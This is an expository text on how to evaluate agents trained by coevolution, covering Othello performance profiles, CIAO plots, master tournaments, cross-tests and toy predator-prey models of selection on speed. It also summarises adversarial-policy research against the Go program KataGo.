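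The tournament could also be biased. Four of the five teams came from some form of coevolution, which might have favored players trained against coevolved opponents, just as random test opponents favor players trained by random sampling. But the teams came from separate runs, so no player had trained against its tournament opponents. If coevolution had produced only players that exploited others from their own run, their advantage should have disappeared against players from other runs.

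### Performance profiles

To explain the disagreement, Jaśkowski and colleagues divided the test opponents by strength. They generated 500,000 random players and estimated the strength of each from its average result in 2,000 games against other random players. They then sorted the players into bins one percentage point wide. A performance profile plots an agent's average result against the opponents in each bin. If $T_d$ is the set of opponents of strength $d$, the profile of agent $a$ is

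$$p_a(d) = F(a; T_d),$$

where $F$ is the usual average over a set of opponents.

An agent's overall average is the sum of these results, weighted by how common each strength is:

$$F(a) = \sum_d q(d)\, p_a(d),$$

where $q(d)$ is the share of opponents with strength $d$. Expected utility against random opponents and the tournament score use very different values of $q$, so they can rank two agents in opposite orders without either being wrong.

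Suppose agent A wins 88% of its games against ordinary opponents and 30% against strong ones, while agent B wins 85% and 60%. If 1% of opponents are strong, A averages 87.4% and B 84.8%. If all of them are strong, B wins twice as often as A. The two averages are equal when one in eleven opponents, or about 9%, is strong.

The real profiles crossed in the same way. Players from random sampling did better than those from the one-population mixture against opponents below a strength of roughly 68%, and worse against stronger ones. Strong opponents were too rare in the random sample for the mixture's advantage against them to make up for its worse results against the rest.

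None of the 500,000 random players reached a strength of 80%. The evolved players in the tournament averaged between 80% and 86%, so a typical one was at least as strong as the best of the random players. The true share of random players above 80% may not be zero, but if it were as high as six in a million, a sample of 500,000 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. Even at that rate, the 10,000 random opponents that an agent's lineage met over a whole run would have only about a 6% chance of including one. Selection against random opponents therefore had almost no chance to reward good play against players this strong.

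*Multi-Criteria Comparison of Coevolution and Temporal Difference Learning on Othello* (Jaśkowski, Szubert and Liskowski, 2014) later showed how much an average result against random opponents can hide. It compared the one-population mixture with temporal difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a player adjusts each prediction of who will win to bring it closer to the prediction it makes one move later. The temporal difference player learned through self-play. Both methods had two million training games per run, and the researchers tuned both for their average result against random opponents.

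| Test | Coevolution mixed with random | Temporal difference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random opponents | 86.97% | 87.26% |
| A hand-designed player | 32.31% | 46.14% |
| Head to head | 21.2% | 78.8% |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant, yet one method won almost four fifths of the points when the two played each other. Their performance profiles crossed at an opponent strength of 50%, where both scored about 87%, almost exactly their averages against random opponents. Most random players are close to average strength, so the overall average mostly measures performance near that strength and hides differences against the weakest and strongest opponents. The coevolved players won nearly 98% of games against the weakest opponents, while the others won 94%.

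The lopsided result also affects how to interpret the 2013 tournament, where the same kind of mixture came first but faced only four other evolutionary methods.

### Tests with stronger opponents

The 2013 profiles did not reach the most interesting opponents, so Jaśkowski and colleagues had to extrapolate the curves to explain the tournament. In *The Performance Profile* (2016), Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues filled this gap by evolving test opponents. Each run evolved players for either high or low strength and stopped when its best player fitted a strength bin that still had room. Several days of computing on 60 processor cores produced 91,727 Othello players with strengths from 3% to 97%.

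They also repeated the training experiment but rewarded the second population simply for beating the players it met. Random sampling and the two-population mixture again shared first place against random opponents, but they were the two worst methods against the strongest opponents. Both kinds of pure coevolution, which came last on the overall average, did significantly better against the strongest opponents and roughly matched the one-population mixture. Random sampling came last in the new tournament, with 47.4%.

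Evolved test opponents may have peculiarities that random ones lack, which could bias the results. Where both kinds were available, the researchers compared the resulting profiles, which differed by at most about 1.5 points for Othello. They couldn't make this comparison at the highest strengths, where they expected the bias to be larger. However, the tournament supports the same conclusion without using the evolved test opponents, so bias alone is unlikely to explain the reversal.

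A deeper limitation is that the horizontal axis measures an opponent's strength by its average result against random players, the measure whose weaknesses the profile was meant to reveal. By this measure, players from random sampling are stronger than those from plain one-population coevolution, but they lost to the coevolved players in both tournaments. A profile is more informative than a single average, but it still treats all opponents of equal average strength as interchangeable.

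Scores against random opponents can be misleading. One hand-designed player, which Othello researchers often use as a benchmark, scored 78.7% against random opponents, less than the average player from any of the five methods. Yet it did better than the one-population mixture against opponents stronger than about 70%, and it did better against opponents of 90% to 96% strength than against those of 80% to 90%. Evolution could have produced this player, since it is also defined by 64 weights, but Jaśkowski and colleagues point out that selection would have discarded it for its poor results against weak and middling opponents.

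The 2016 work also tested the five methods on a second game, an iterated prisoner's dilemma with nine levels of cooperation. The one-population mixture had the highest average against random opponents, at 98.3%, compared with 96.8% for random sampling, and it did best at every opponent strength. Against opponents of 97% strength, random sampling scored 17 to 26 points lower than the other four methods, so its weakness against strong opponents isn't limited to Othello. But the second game is a fairly simple test, because a player wins by outscoring its opponent, and one that always defects can't lose.

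This result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that coevolving opponents add nothing to random ones. The size of the random sample may explain the difference. Chong and colleagues used 10,000 random opponents in their mixture, enough to estimate expected utility precisely. The 2016 mixture used 25, so coevolving opponents could add more information.

### Why random opponents still help coevolution

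In both Othello tournaments, each method scored higher when it mixed random opponents with coevolving ones than when it used coevolving opponents alone. In 2013, replacing half of the coevolving opponents with random ones raised the one-population method's score from 50.0% to 54.9% and the two-population method's from 46.2% to 51.3%. Jaśkowski and colleagues call this puzzling. After many generations, a mediocre random player should be no challenge to an evolved one, so it isn't obvious how the results of games between them could help selection.

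Their tentative explanation is that random opponents prevent forgetting, in which a population loses a skill because its current opponents no longer test it. Suppose a mutation gains 5 points against the rest of the population but loses 10 against players outside it. In pure coevolution, fitness rises by 5 and the mutation spreads. If half of the opponents are random, fitness changes by $(5 - 10)/2 = -2.5$, and selection removes it. Even weak random opponents can have this effect, as long as they are varied enough to expose the loss.

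However, the experiment didn't measure forgetting. The random opponents might have helped for another reason, such as by distinguishing players that got identical results against their relatives. A useful comparison would replace the random opponents with stored champions from earlier generations, which should also expose forgotten skills.

Samothrakis, Lucas and colleagues (2013) provide indirect support in *Coevolving Game-Playing Agents*, where they studied the same game with the same kind of weighted board evaluation. They identify cycling, caused by intransitivity between players, as one of the main reasons coevolution often produces mediocre results. They proposed ways to detect cycling and an algorithm to reduce it, which found extremely strong players of this type. If cycling holds plain coevolution back, the poor scores of coevolved players against random opponents may reflect a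 fault that better algorithms can correct, and those scores would be weaker evidence against evolving opponents in general.

The usefulness of random opponents also depends on how well the agents can play. The players in these experiments evaluated the Othello board with a crude list of 64 weights, and even the best lost or drew a noticeable share of their games against random opponents. *On Scalability, Generalization, and Hybridization of Coevolutionary Learning* (Szubert, Jaśkowski and Krawiec, 2013) instead used n-tuple networks, which look up values for whole patterns of squares. Its strongest method against unseen opponents was a hybrid of coevolution and temporal difference learning, although purely evolutionary methods did better against a fixed hand-designed player. Jaśkowski and colleagues warn that players built on such networks may win nearly 100% of their games against every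 random opponent. Random sampling then saturates, as training against a single weak opponent does, and drawing new random players every generation no longer helps.

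## How can real progress be told from apparent progress?

A score of 80% against random opponents means the same thing in generation 10 as in generation 100, because the distribution of opponents hasn't changed. In coevolution, a fitness curve compares $F(a_t; B_t)$ with $F(a_{t-1}; B_{t-1})$, where $a_t$ is an agent and $B_t$ its opponents in generation $t$, so both the agent and the opponents it is measured against change from one point to the next. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call such curves "effectively meaningless".

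Suppose, as a simplification, that a single number describes each side's skill. Predators catch half of the prey when the two numbers are equal, and each point of advantage for the predators triples the odds of a catch. Both sides start at zero.

| What happens | Predator skill | Prey skill | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side changes | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Both improve equally | 5 | 5 | 50% |
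| Only the predators improve | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Only the prey get worse | 0 | −1 | 75% |
| Both improve, the prey by more | 4 | 5 | 25% |

The first two rows show the Red Queen problem again. The capture rate doesn't distinguish the third row from the fourth either, and in the last row it halves even though the predators have improved by four points.

### Local, historical and global progress

Comparing agents from different generations against the same opponents can reveal real progress. In *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi (2007) distinguishes three kinds of progress based on which opponents the comparison uses. Later work usually credits this distinction to a 2009 paper by Miconi.

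- **Local progress:** new agents do better than their ancestors against the current opponents.
- **Historical progress:** new agents do better than their ancestors against all the opponents that the run has produced so far.
- **Global progress:** new agents do better than their ancestors against all possible opponents.

Natural selection directly produces only local progress. A hall of fame can extend this to historical progress by including past opponents in the current test. No algorithm can enforce global progress in this way, because that would require testing agents against opponents nobody has found yet. Simione and Nolfi (2019) use a more practical version of global progress, defined as effectiveness against new competitors, because experimenters can sample those competitors.

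Historical progress can even come with a global loss. Suppose a run has produced 10 of 1,000 possible opponents. Agent X beats 6 of the 10 and agent Y beats 5, but over the full 1,000, X beats 300 and Y beats 700. Replacing Y with X is then historical progress but a large global loss. Miconi credits Sevan Ficici with proving that this can happen whenever the goal is expected utility, even if the algorithm remembers every opponent. If the goal is a Nash equilibrium, historical progress does guarantee global progress, but only if the algorithm discards nothing, and the solution may have to be a mixture of strategies.

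In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano found that in one setting, robots evolved with a hall of fame were better at beating the opponents their ancestors had faced, but lost to robots evolved without one.

### Replaying the run's own history

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who evolved simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed an early test called "current individual versus ancestral opponents", or CIAO. The experimenter saves the best agent of each generation on both sides. After the run, the best pursuer of each generation plays the best evaders of that generation and every earlier one. Each result becomes a shaded cell in a triangular plot.

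If progress is steady, the shading changes smoothly, because agents beat their opponents' distant ancestors by wider margins than recent ones. Regular cycling should produce diagonal bands, because an agent beats opponents from 10 generations ago, loses to those from 20 generations ago, and beats those from 30.

Real plots seldom look like either. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 in the literature, of which 8 showed progress, 4 showed none, and 10 were "tartan", an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan plots as evidence of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock tested this with two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players. Each player was a set of three probabilities, one per move. With this simple encoding, the populations cycled about every 40 generations, and image processing brought out clear diagonal bands. But irregular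 cycling gives a tartan plot, and so can random drift, in which strategies change without consistent selection. Telling irregular cycling from drift takes other evidence, such as a record of which moves the best players favoured in each generation.

Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament also tests agents against future opponents. The best agent of every generation plays the best opponent of every generation, so a run of 100 generations needs 10,000 contests. Under ideal progress, whichever agent came from the later generation would win, and a grid of the results would split along its diagonal into predator wins and prey wins. In a typical run of Nolfi and Floreano's basic experiment, the two halves of the grid looked much the same.

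A full tournament between the champions of every generation takes a lot of computation in long runs. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved simulated creatures for 500 generations to compete for a cube. They sampled roughly every tenth champion, which cut the tournament from 250,000 contests to 2,500 and made the plot easier to read.

One of their plots shows how local progress can lead a population to discard a better creature. The eleventh sampled champion of one population could beat every sampled champion of the other, earlier or later. By the next sample, the population had replaced it with a creature that did even better against the current opponent. The other population then found a counter-strategy to the newcomer and took the lead, although the discarded champion would have beaten that counter-strategy.

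A master tournament is still a weak test of global progress, because even the future opponents, which are new to an agent, descend from the opponents that shaped it. Miconi compares tests of this kind to grading a classifier on its own training data. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, however, accepts results against future opponents as an indication of global progress.

### Opponents from other runs

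Here is an invented run of four generations whose master tournament is perfect. A tick means that the evader escapes.

| Evader | Pursuer 1 | Pursuer 2 | Pursuer 3 | Pursuer 4 | Escapes in its own run | Escapes from the final pursuers of 40 other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | ✓ | – | – | – | 1 of 4 | 20 |
| Generation 2 | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 2 of 4 | 18 |
| Generation 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 3 of 4 | 13 |
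| Generation 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 of 4 | 8 |

Every evader escapes from all the pursuers up to its own generation, and every new pursuer catches all the earlier evaders, so both sides make perfect historical progress. The fitness curve doesn't show this progress, because each evader escapes from its contemporary and so always scores 100%. But the evaders get steadily worse against pursuers from other runs. This could happen if all four pursuers chased from behind, so that the evaders learned to flee in a straight line, while many pursuers in the other runs cut across their path.

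The last column is a cross-test, in which agents play opponents from independent runs. A good result is a score against these opponents that keeps rising from one generation to the next. Miconi and Channon tried this with two runs of two populations each. Several champions from one population had perfect records in their own run, but only two of them came close to beating all 150 sampled champions of the other three populations. Another population also had champions with perfect records in their own run, yet it mostly did worse in the wider test than a population that had none. Each population's three opponents included the one it had evolved against, so a test against only the other run's populations would have been stricter.

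Cross-tests can also compare training methods, but the result depends on which generations are compared. Suppose one method always produces agents that beat half of all opponents, while another produces agents that beat none for the first 60% of the run and all of them after that. Averaged over the whole run, the first method scores 50% and the second 40%, but the second is the better choice for anyone with time to finish the run. Miconi therefore compares champions that took the same number of training contests to produce, and tracks how the comparison changes over time.

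Agents from independent runs can still share a weakness if the runs use the same simulator, controller and learning rule. Held-out opponents from a different source, such as programs written by people, can reveal that weakness if at least some of them exploit it. Champions from successive generations all play the same set of opponents, and a rising score is again a good result. The average can still hide poor performance against strong opponents, as the performance profiles for Othello showed. The set also stops being held out if the experimenter tries twenty versions of an algorithm and keeps whichever scores best on it, because the test opponents have then influenced selection.

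### An opponent trained against the frozen agent

The most demanding test is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent with the sole aim of beating it. If $b'$ is the trained opponent, then

$$\min_b g(a, b) \le g(a, b'),$$

so its success puts a ceiling on the agent's worst-case result. Failure establishes much less, since a better search might have found a winning opponent.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by self-play, a form of coevolution, and plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in "visits" per move.

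The new player, called an adversary, trained only on its own moves in games against frozen copies of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but could not see its weights. The adversary began with a random network, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule against premature passing stopped this completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program, which gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

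This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo playing with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is well above the best humans. When KataGo used ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

A trained opponent might also win by being a better player, which would reveal no particular flaw in the loser. Wang and colleagues ruled this out by having amateurs play the adversary, and the amateurs won. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so the results are intransitive even though KataGo is superhuman.

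The weakness also suggests that cross-tests can miss a flaw that several programs share. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A human expert who had studied the adversary's games beat several Go programs with the same strategy. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before, although Go enthusiasts, including professionals, had played KataGo for years.

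### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version playing at just 32 visits. But after further training against the new versions, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each: more training on such positions, an arms race between KataGo and a series of adversaries, and a different kind of neural network called a vision transformer.

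| Program attacked | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 512 | 81% |
| Go program built on a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attacks in the table use some version of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot safely recapture. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits.

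The arms race is a real case like the one in the invented table of evaders. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo, using a modest amount of search, beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. The 81% comes from an adversary outside the series, which never played the intermediate versions and used less than 5% as much computation as the final KataGo.

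After KataGo was trained against attacks, the outside adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, whereas the original attack had won 97% against the undefended program. But the last adversary in the series won 42% even at 65,536 visits. Besides the win rate, it is therefore useful to measure how much computation is needed to find a winning attack. By that measure, the training made KataGo somewhat more robust.

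Three of the adversaries in the series did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, which made those versions look safer than the rest, but the ninth adversary then beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training.

### What a defeat by a specialist means

None of this makes KataGo a poor Go player. Miconi imagines an agent A that beats every opponent except Z, while Z loses to everyone except A. If only the game between them counted, Z would be the better player, which is absurd by most standards. If Z is one of 1,000 equally likely opponents, losing to it lowers A's average win rate by 0.1 percentage points.

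A trained opponent thus measures an agent's worst-case performance and shows almost nothing about its expected utility. As with the Dodger and the interceptor, the weakness it finds matters most when an attacker can study the agent, for example by copying the program and practising against it.

### Noise in match results

All of these tests use a limited number of games, so their results have margins of error. The margin is about one percentage point for the adversary's 97.3% win rate over 1,000 games, and about 12 points for its 72% win rate over 50 games when KataGo searched ten million visits. When KataGo searched one million visits, the adversary won 82% of 50 games. The 10-point difference has a margin of about 16 points, so these two results alone don't establish that the extra search helped KataGo, although results at other search levels do show the adversary's win rate falling as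 search increases.

Choosing the agent with the highest score as champion biases the estimate of its ability upward. If 40 agents each have a true win rate of 50%, and the experimenter plays some games with each and picks the top scorer, that agent's measured win rate will probably be above 50%.

| Games per agent | Expected score of the champion | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 50% |
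| 100 | 61% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 50% |

If the agents are equally skilled and play 10 games each, the top scorer appears to win five games out of six, entirely through luck. When agents do differ in skill, the top scorer is probably better than average, but its score still exaggerates its advantage. Discarding the games used for selection and scoring that agent again in new ones corrects this. It requires 1,000 new games for one agent, compared with 40,000 for the whole population.

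CIAO plots and master tournaments make the champions compete again, so their original inflated scores do not affect the results. But a mediocre agent that got lucky can still represent its generation, and this may cause a sudden dip in the plot even if the population has not become worse. Single cells are also unreliable, because Nolfi and Floreano played only one contest per pair, from random starting orientations. Only patterns across many cells provide much evidence.

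Playing more games between two agents gives more information only if the games can differ. If neither agent makes random choices, they will play the same game every time they start from the same position. Comparing training methods also requires many independent training runs, because games between two champions measure only those two agents, however many are played.

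## How do coevolving opponents change which traits, such as speed, are rewarded?

A tournament can show that one agent beats another without showing which traits selection favoured as they evolved. Whether a predator benefits from more speed depends on its prey, because speed usually has drawbacks, such as higher energy use, poorer control or less room in the body for better eyes.

Selection on a trait is the change in average result per unit of the trait, given the current opponents, minus the change in cost. If $x$ is the trait, $F(x; B)$ the average result against the opponents $B$, and $c(x)$ the cost, then

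$$S(x; B) = \frac{\partial F(x; B)}{\partial x} - c'(x).$$

Suppose one more unit of speed would raise a predator's capture rate by 10 percentage points but have drawbacks equivalent to losing 4 points. Selection on speed, $S$, is then +6 points per unit, and slightly faster mutants tend to leave more offspring. When $S$ is negative, slightly slower mutants tend to leave more.

Since $F$ is an average over opponents, its slope is the average of the slopes for each opponent. An opponent contributes to selection on speed only if a small change in speed would change the result against it. Prey that the predator always catches or never catches contribute nothing.

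### A toy model of a chase

The following model is a toy with invented numbers. A predator with speed $v$ catches prey with speed $u$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(v-u)}},$$

and each side pays 0.1 per unit of its own speed. The predator's fitness is $p - 0.1v$ and the prey's is $1 - p - 0.1u$. An extra unit of speed changes the capture rate by $4p(1-p)$, upwards if the predator speeds up and downwards if the prey does, so the table below applies to both sides.

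| Predator's speed minus prey's | Capture rate | Gain per unit of speed | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.03% | 0.001 | −0.099 |
| −1 | 2% | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| −0.5 | 12% | 0.42 | +0.32 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.42 | +0.32 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 99.97% | 0.001 | −0.099 |

If the prey's speed is fixed at 1, the best predator speed is where the gain from extra speed equals its cost, $4p(1-p) = 0.1$, which gives $v \approx 1.91$. A predator with this speed catches 97% of the prey in training, but only about 1% of prey with speed 3.

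The predator evolved only as much speed as was worthwhile against its training prey, and selection removes any speed above 1.91. It has no trick that works on just one opponent.

Adding some fast prey to the fixed set may not help. If half the prey have speed 1 and half have speed 3, the best predator speed is about 3.72, with a fitness of 0.60. But a population that evolved against the slow prey starts near 1.9, where a little more speed hardly improves its chances against the fast ones. Selection there favours slightly slower predators, and the population settles near 1.76 with a fitness of 0.30. To escape, the population needs a single mutation that adds about 0.7 units of speed. Including prey with speeds between 1 and 3 would make smaller increases beneficial.

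### What happens when the prey responds

If the two sides instead take turns switching to the best speed against the other's current speed, the side that has just switched is faster by about 0.91.

| Response | Predator speed | Prey speed | Capture rate | Fitness of the side that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Predator speeds up | 1.91 | 1.00 | 97% | 0.78 |
| 2. Prey speeds up | 1.91 | 2.82 | 3% | 0.69 |
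| 3. Predator speeds up | 3.73 | 2.82 | 97% | 0.60 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 9. Predator speeds up | 9.18 | 8.27 | 97% | 0.06 |
| 10. Prey stops running | 9.18 | 0 | 100% | 0.00 |
| 11. Predator slows down | 0.91 | 0 | 97% | 0.88 |
| 12. Prey speeds up | 0.91 | 1.82 | 3% | 0.79 |

A predator that outruns prey with speed $u$ has a fitness of about $0.88 - 0.1u$, and the same formula applies to prey facing a predator with speed $u$. Once the other side's speed passes about 8.8, outrunning it gives a negative fitness. Standing still gives a fitness of almost exactly zero, so the trailing side does better by standing still. The other side then no longer needs its speed, and the race restarts. The predator gives up in the second race, and the two sides alternate after that.

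No pair of fixed speeds is a Nash equilibrium in this model. Stopping the same run at response 9 would give a predator speed of 9.18, while stopping at response 11 would give 0.91. The predator from response 11 would catch almost none of the prey from response 9.

How far the race goes depends heavily on the penalty for speed. With a penalty of 0.01 per unit of speed, the race continues until one side's speed passes about 98. With a penalty of 1 or more, neither side gains by running. A limit on speed can also end the race. If neither side can exceed a speed of 3, both settle at 3, the capture rate is 50%, and any further advantage has to come from some other trait.

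It is a strong assumption that each side moves straight to its best response, because mutations are often small. When they are, only the slope of fitness with respect to speed matters. If both sides start at the same speed and evolve equally fast, the slope stays at +0.90 for both, and both keep getting faster. Above a speed of 5, either side would have higher fitness if it stopped moving, but slowing down slightly lowers its fitness. The restart therefore needs a large mutation, such as a change in a robot's controller that makes it freeze instead of flee.

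*Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024) uses a similar model of running speed and also finds that selection is strongest when the two sides are equally fast. Predators and prey each vary around a mean speed, and the faster animal wins each encounter. When one species is far ahead, selection weakens for both. If nearly every attack succeeds, a slightly faster prey animal still dies when a predator finds it, so its lifespan depends mostly on luck. Speed has no drawbacks in the model, so the race never ends. In many cases, the speed gap between the species settles at a constant size and the capture rate stays flat while both keep getting faster.

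### Unequal selection on the two sides

The toy model treats predator and prey alike, whereas the life-dinner principle predicts stronger selection on prey because they have more to lose. McLean and colleagues tested whether that prediction holds after accounting for the rest of the animals' lives.

In their first model, each predator attacks at a rate $a$ and succeeds with probability $p$. There are $N_x$ prey and $N_y$ predators. Prey die of other causes at a rate $\mu_x$ and predators at a rate $\mu_y$, while $b$ measures how easily a predator starves when its hunts fail. With fitness proportional to lifespan, selection is stronger on the prey only if

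$$b < (ap)^2 \, \frac{N_y}{N_x} \, \frac{\mu_y}{\mu_x}.$$

If $a = 1$, $p = 0.5$, $b = 0.1$ and both background death rates are 1, then with equal numbers of predators and prey, the right-hand side is 0.25 and selection on prey is twice as strong as on predators. With ten prey per predator, the right-hand side falls to 0.025 and selection on predators is about 3.5 times as strong as on prey. A failed escape is still fatal, but each prey animal now meets predators so rarely that being better at escaping adds little to its expected lifespan. Biologists call this the rare-enemy principle, and because prey usually outnumber their predators, it can easily outweigh the life-dinner principle.

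In software, the experimenter creates these asymmetries, sometimes by accident. Two populations of equal size that meet only each other have no rare enemy. But simulated prey might search for food in nine of every ten episodes and escape from predators in only one. If every episode counts equally, selection for escape speed is then a tenth as strong as it would be with predators in every episode. Selection on the predators is not reduced, because they hunt in every episode.

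### Rewarding quick wins

The scoring rule can produce fast agents without any arms race. In another invented chase, the prey starts 10 units ahead and runs directly away at speed 1. A predator with speed $v$ catches it after $10/(v-1)$ steps, and the chase lasts at most 20 steps. One scoring rule gives 1 point for any capture, and the other gives $1 - t/20$ points for a capture after $t$ steps.

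| Predator speed | Steps to capture | Win-or-lose score | Time-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.90 |

Under the win-or-lose rule, every predator with a speed of at least 1.5 gets a perfect score, so selection for more speed stops there. The time-based score keeps rising with speed, but by less and less. If each unit of speed again lowers the score by 0.1, the best speed is 1.5 under the win-or-lose rule and about 3.24 under the time-based one.

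The second predator trained only against prey with speed 1, but it could also catch prey with speeds up to about 2.74 within the time limit. A time-based score can therefore produce useful extra ability even when the training opponent is weak. But it improves only the trait that shortens the contest, so the faster predator may be no better at catching prey that turn.

A time-based score can restore selection on a side that always loses. Against a predator with speed 2, prey slower than 1.5 never survive the full 20 steps, so they all score zero under a win-or-lose rule. But prey with speed 0 last 5 steps, and prey with speed 1 last 10. If the score counts survival time, the faster prey reproduce more, and the population can improve towards speeds at which some prey escape.

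Reinforcement learning often rewards speed even when the designer rewards only winning, because many algorithms discount later rewards by a constant factor per step. With a factor of 0.995, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 61% as much as an immediate one, so an agent that already wins every time still gains by winning sooner.

### Attackers that learned to rush

*Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) gives an example of agents discovering speed against opponents that were also learning. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, so the experiment has no population or reproduction.

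The game board has 10 lanes, each 30 tiles long. Four defenders stay near one end, where they can move sideways, shoot, heal themselves or use a special ability. At the other end, a single attacker creates units that advance down the lanes. It chooses each unit's lane, health, damage, speed, range and other attributes, and better units require disproportionately more energy. The attacker wins if a unit reaches the defenders' end or if any defender's health falls to zero.

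One tactic the attackers learned, which Hill calls the Rusher strategy, uses units with very high speed and minimal other attributes to race past the defenders. Two others depend on units working together. Flanking sends units down both sides of the board at nearly the same time. In the tandem tactic, a tough unit shields a damaging one behind it. The defenders learned both to spread out across the lanes and to gather in one lane to concentrate their fire.

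Hill then trained each side separately against an opponent that chose its actions at random. The table gives the share of episodes in which each tactic appeared, averaged over 100 runs of 500 training episodes.

| Tactic | Both sides learned | One side learned, opponent acted at random | Both acted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker: flanking | 94.0% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Attacker: tandem | 98.2% | 21.2% | 6.7% |
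| Defenders: spreading | 92.6% | 13.2% | 0.8% |
| Defenders: focusing | 81.4% | 9.3% | 0.5% |

All four tactics appeared in over 80% of episodes with learning opponents and in under 22% with random ones. This fits the idea that coordination helps only against opponents that can counter simpler play. An attacker has little reason to use a shield if the defenders move at random.

Comparing counts per episode can mislead, because a longer episode gives a tactic more chances to appear. Episodes lasted 83 steps on average when both sides learned, but only 14 when a learning attacker faced random defenders. Attackers flanked 4.85 times per episode in the first case and 0.184 times in the second, a 26-fold difference. Per step, the difference is only about fourfold, and the same is true of the tandem tactic. For the defenders, counting per step increases the difference, because their episodes against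 a random attacker lasted 216 steps. Per step, defenders trained against a learning attacker spread out about 50 times as often as those trained against a random one.

The automatic counts are also cruder than you would expect from their names. The tandem count goes up whenever the attacker places a unit in a lane that contains one from the previous step, even if the first unit isn't tough enough to shield the second.

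Episode lengths against different opponents don't show which agents were better, and Hill did not report testing both sets of defenders against the same held-out attackers.

The evidence for speed is weaker still. Hill describes the rush but doesn't give its frequency or the average speed of the units. The reward also favoured quick wins, since the attacker received 1 point for winning and lost 0.001 per step. A win after 14 steps was therefore worth 0.069 more than one after 83. That is small compared with the point for winning, but once an attacker wins every time, winning faster is nearly the only way to increase its reward. The reward may therefore have favoured fast units against random defenders too.

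A matched experiment could separate these effects. It would start from the same agents and use the same scoring rule, costs and amount of training, but freeze the opponents in half of the runs and let them evolve in the other half. The experimenter would measure top speed at regular intervals and test both sets of agents against opponents that neither had met. Neither Hill nor any of the experiments below reports such a comparison for speed.

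### Eyes, bodies and other ways to win

A race in which both sides only get faster is a special case. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) points out that such escalation, as in chase speed against flight speed or claws against shells, requires the possible responses to lie along only a few axes. Real prey have other options, and Miller and Cliff (1994) review how pursuit often leads to protean behaviour, escape movements that are hard to predict because unpredictability itself helps the animal survive. Unpredictable turns can make a predator's extra speed less useful, or even harmful if the predator overshoots.

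Fish often escape predators that can swim much faster than they can. Aquatic predators typically eat prey about a fifth of their own length, and swimming speed rises roughly in proportion to length, so the predator can often swim about five times as fast. One explanation for the escapes is that smaller prey make up for being slower with another ability, such as turning more tightly.

In robot experiments, the designer decides which of these options evolution can explore. Nolfi and Floreano gave their prey robots twice the top speed of the predators and let only the controllers evolve, so selection could change only how a robot used its speed. The prey alternated between running and standing still.

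Cliff and Miller also let the eyes of their simulated pursuers and evaders evolve. Predators usually ended up with eyes at the front of the body, like cheetahs, and prey with eyes that pointed sideways or even backwards, like gazelles. This makes sense because a pursuer needs to keep its target in view, while an evader needs to notice an approach from behind. But selection would also favor backward-facing eyes against a fixed pursuer that attacked from behind. The difference between the two sides therefore shows that selection depends on an agent's role in the chase, but it doesn't show that the effect requires coevolution.

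In *Co-evolving Task-Dependent Visual Morphologies in Predator-Prey Experiments*, Buason and Ziemke (2003) let the view angle and range of each robot's camera evolve together with its controller. The predators tended to evolve a narrow, long-range view, and the prey a wide, shorter-range one. Buason and Ziemke also made some parameters depend on others, so that a wider view could reduce top speed.

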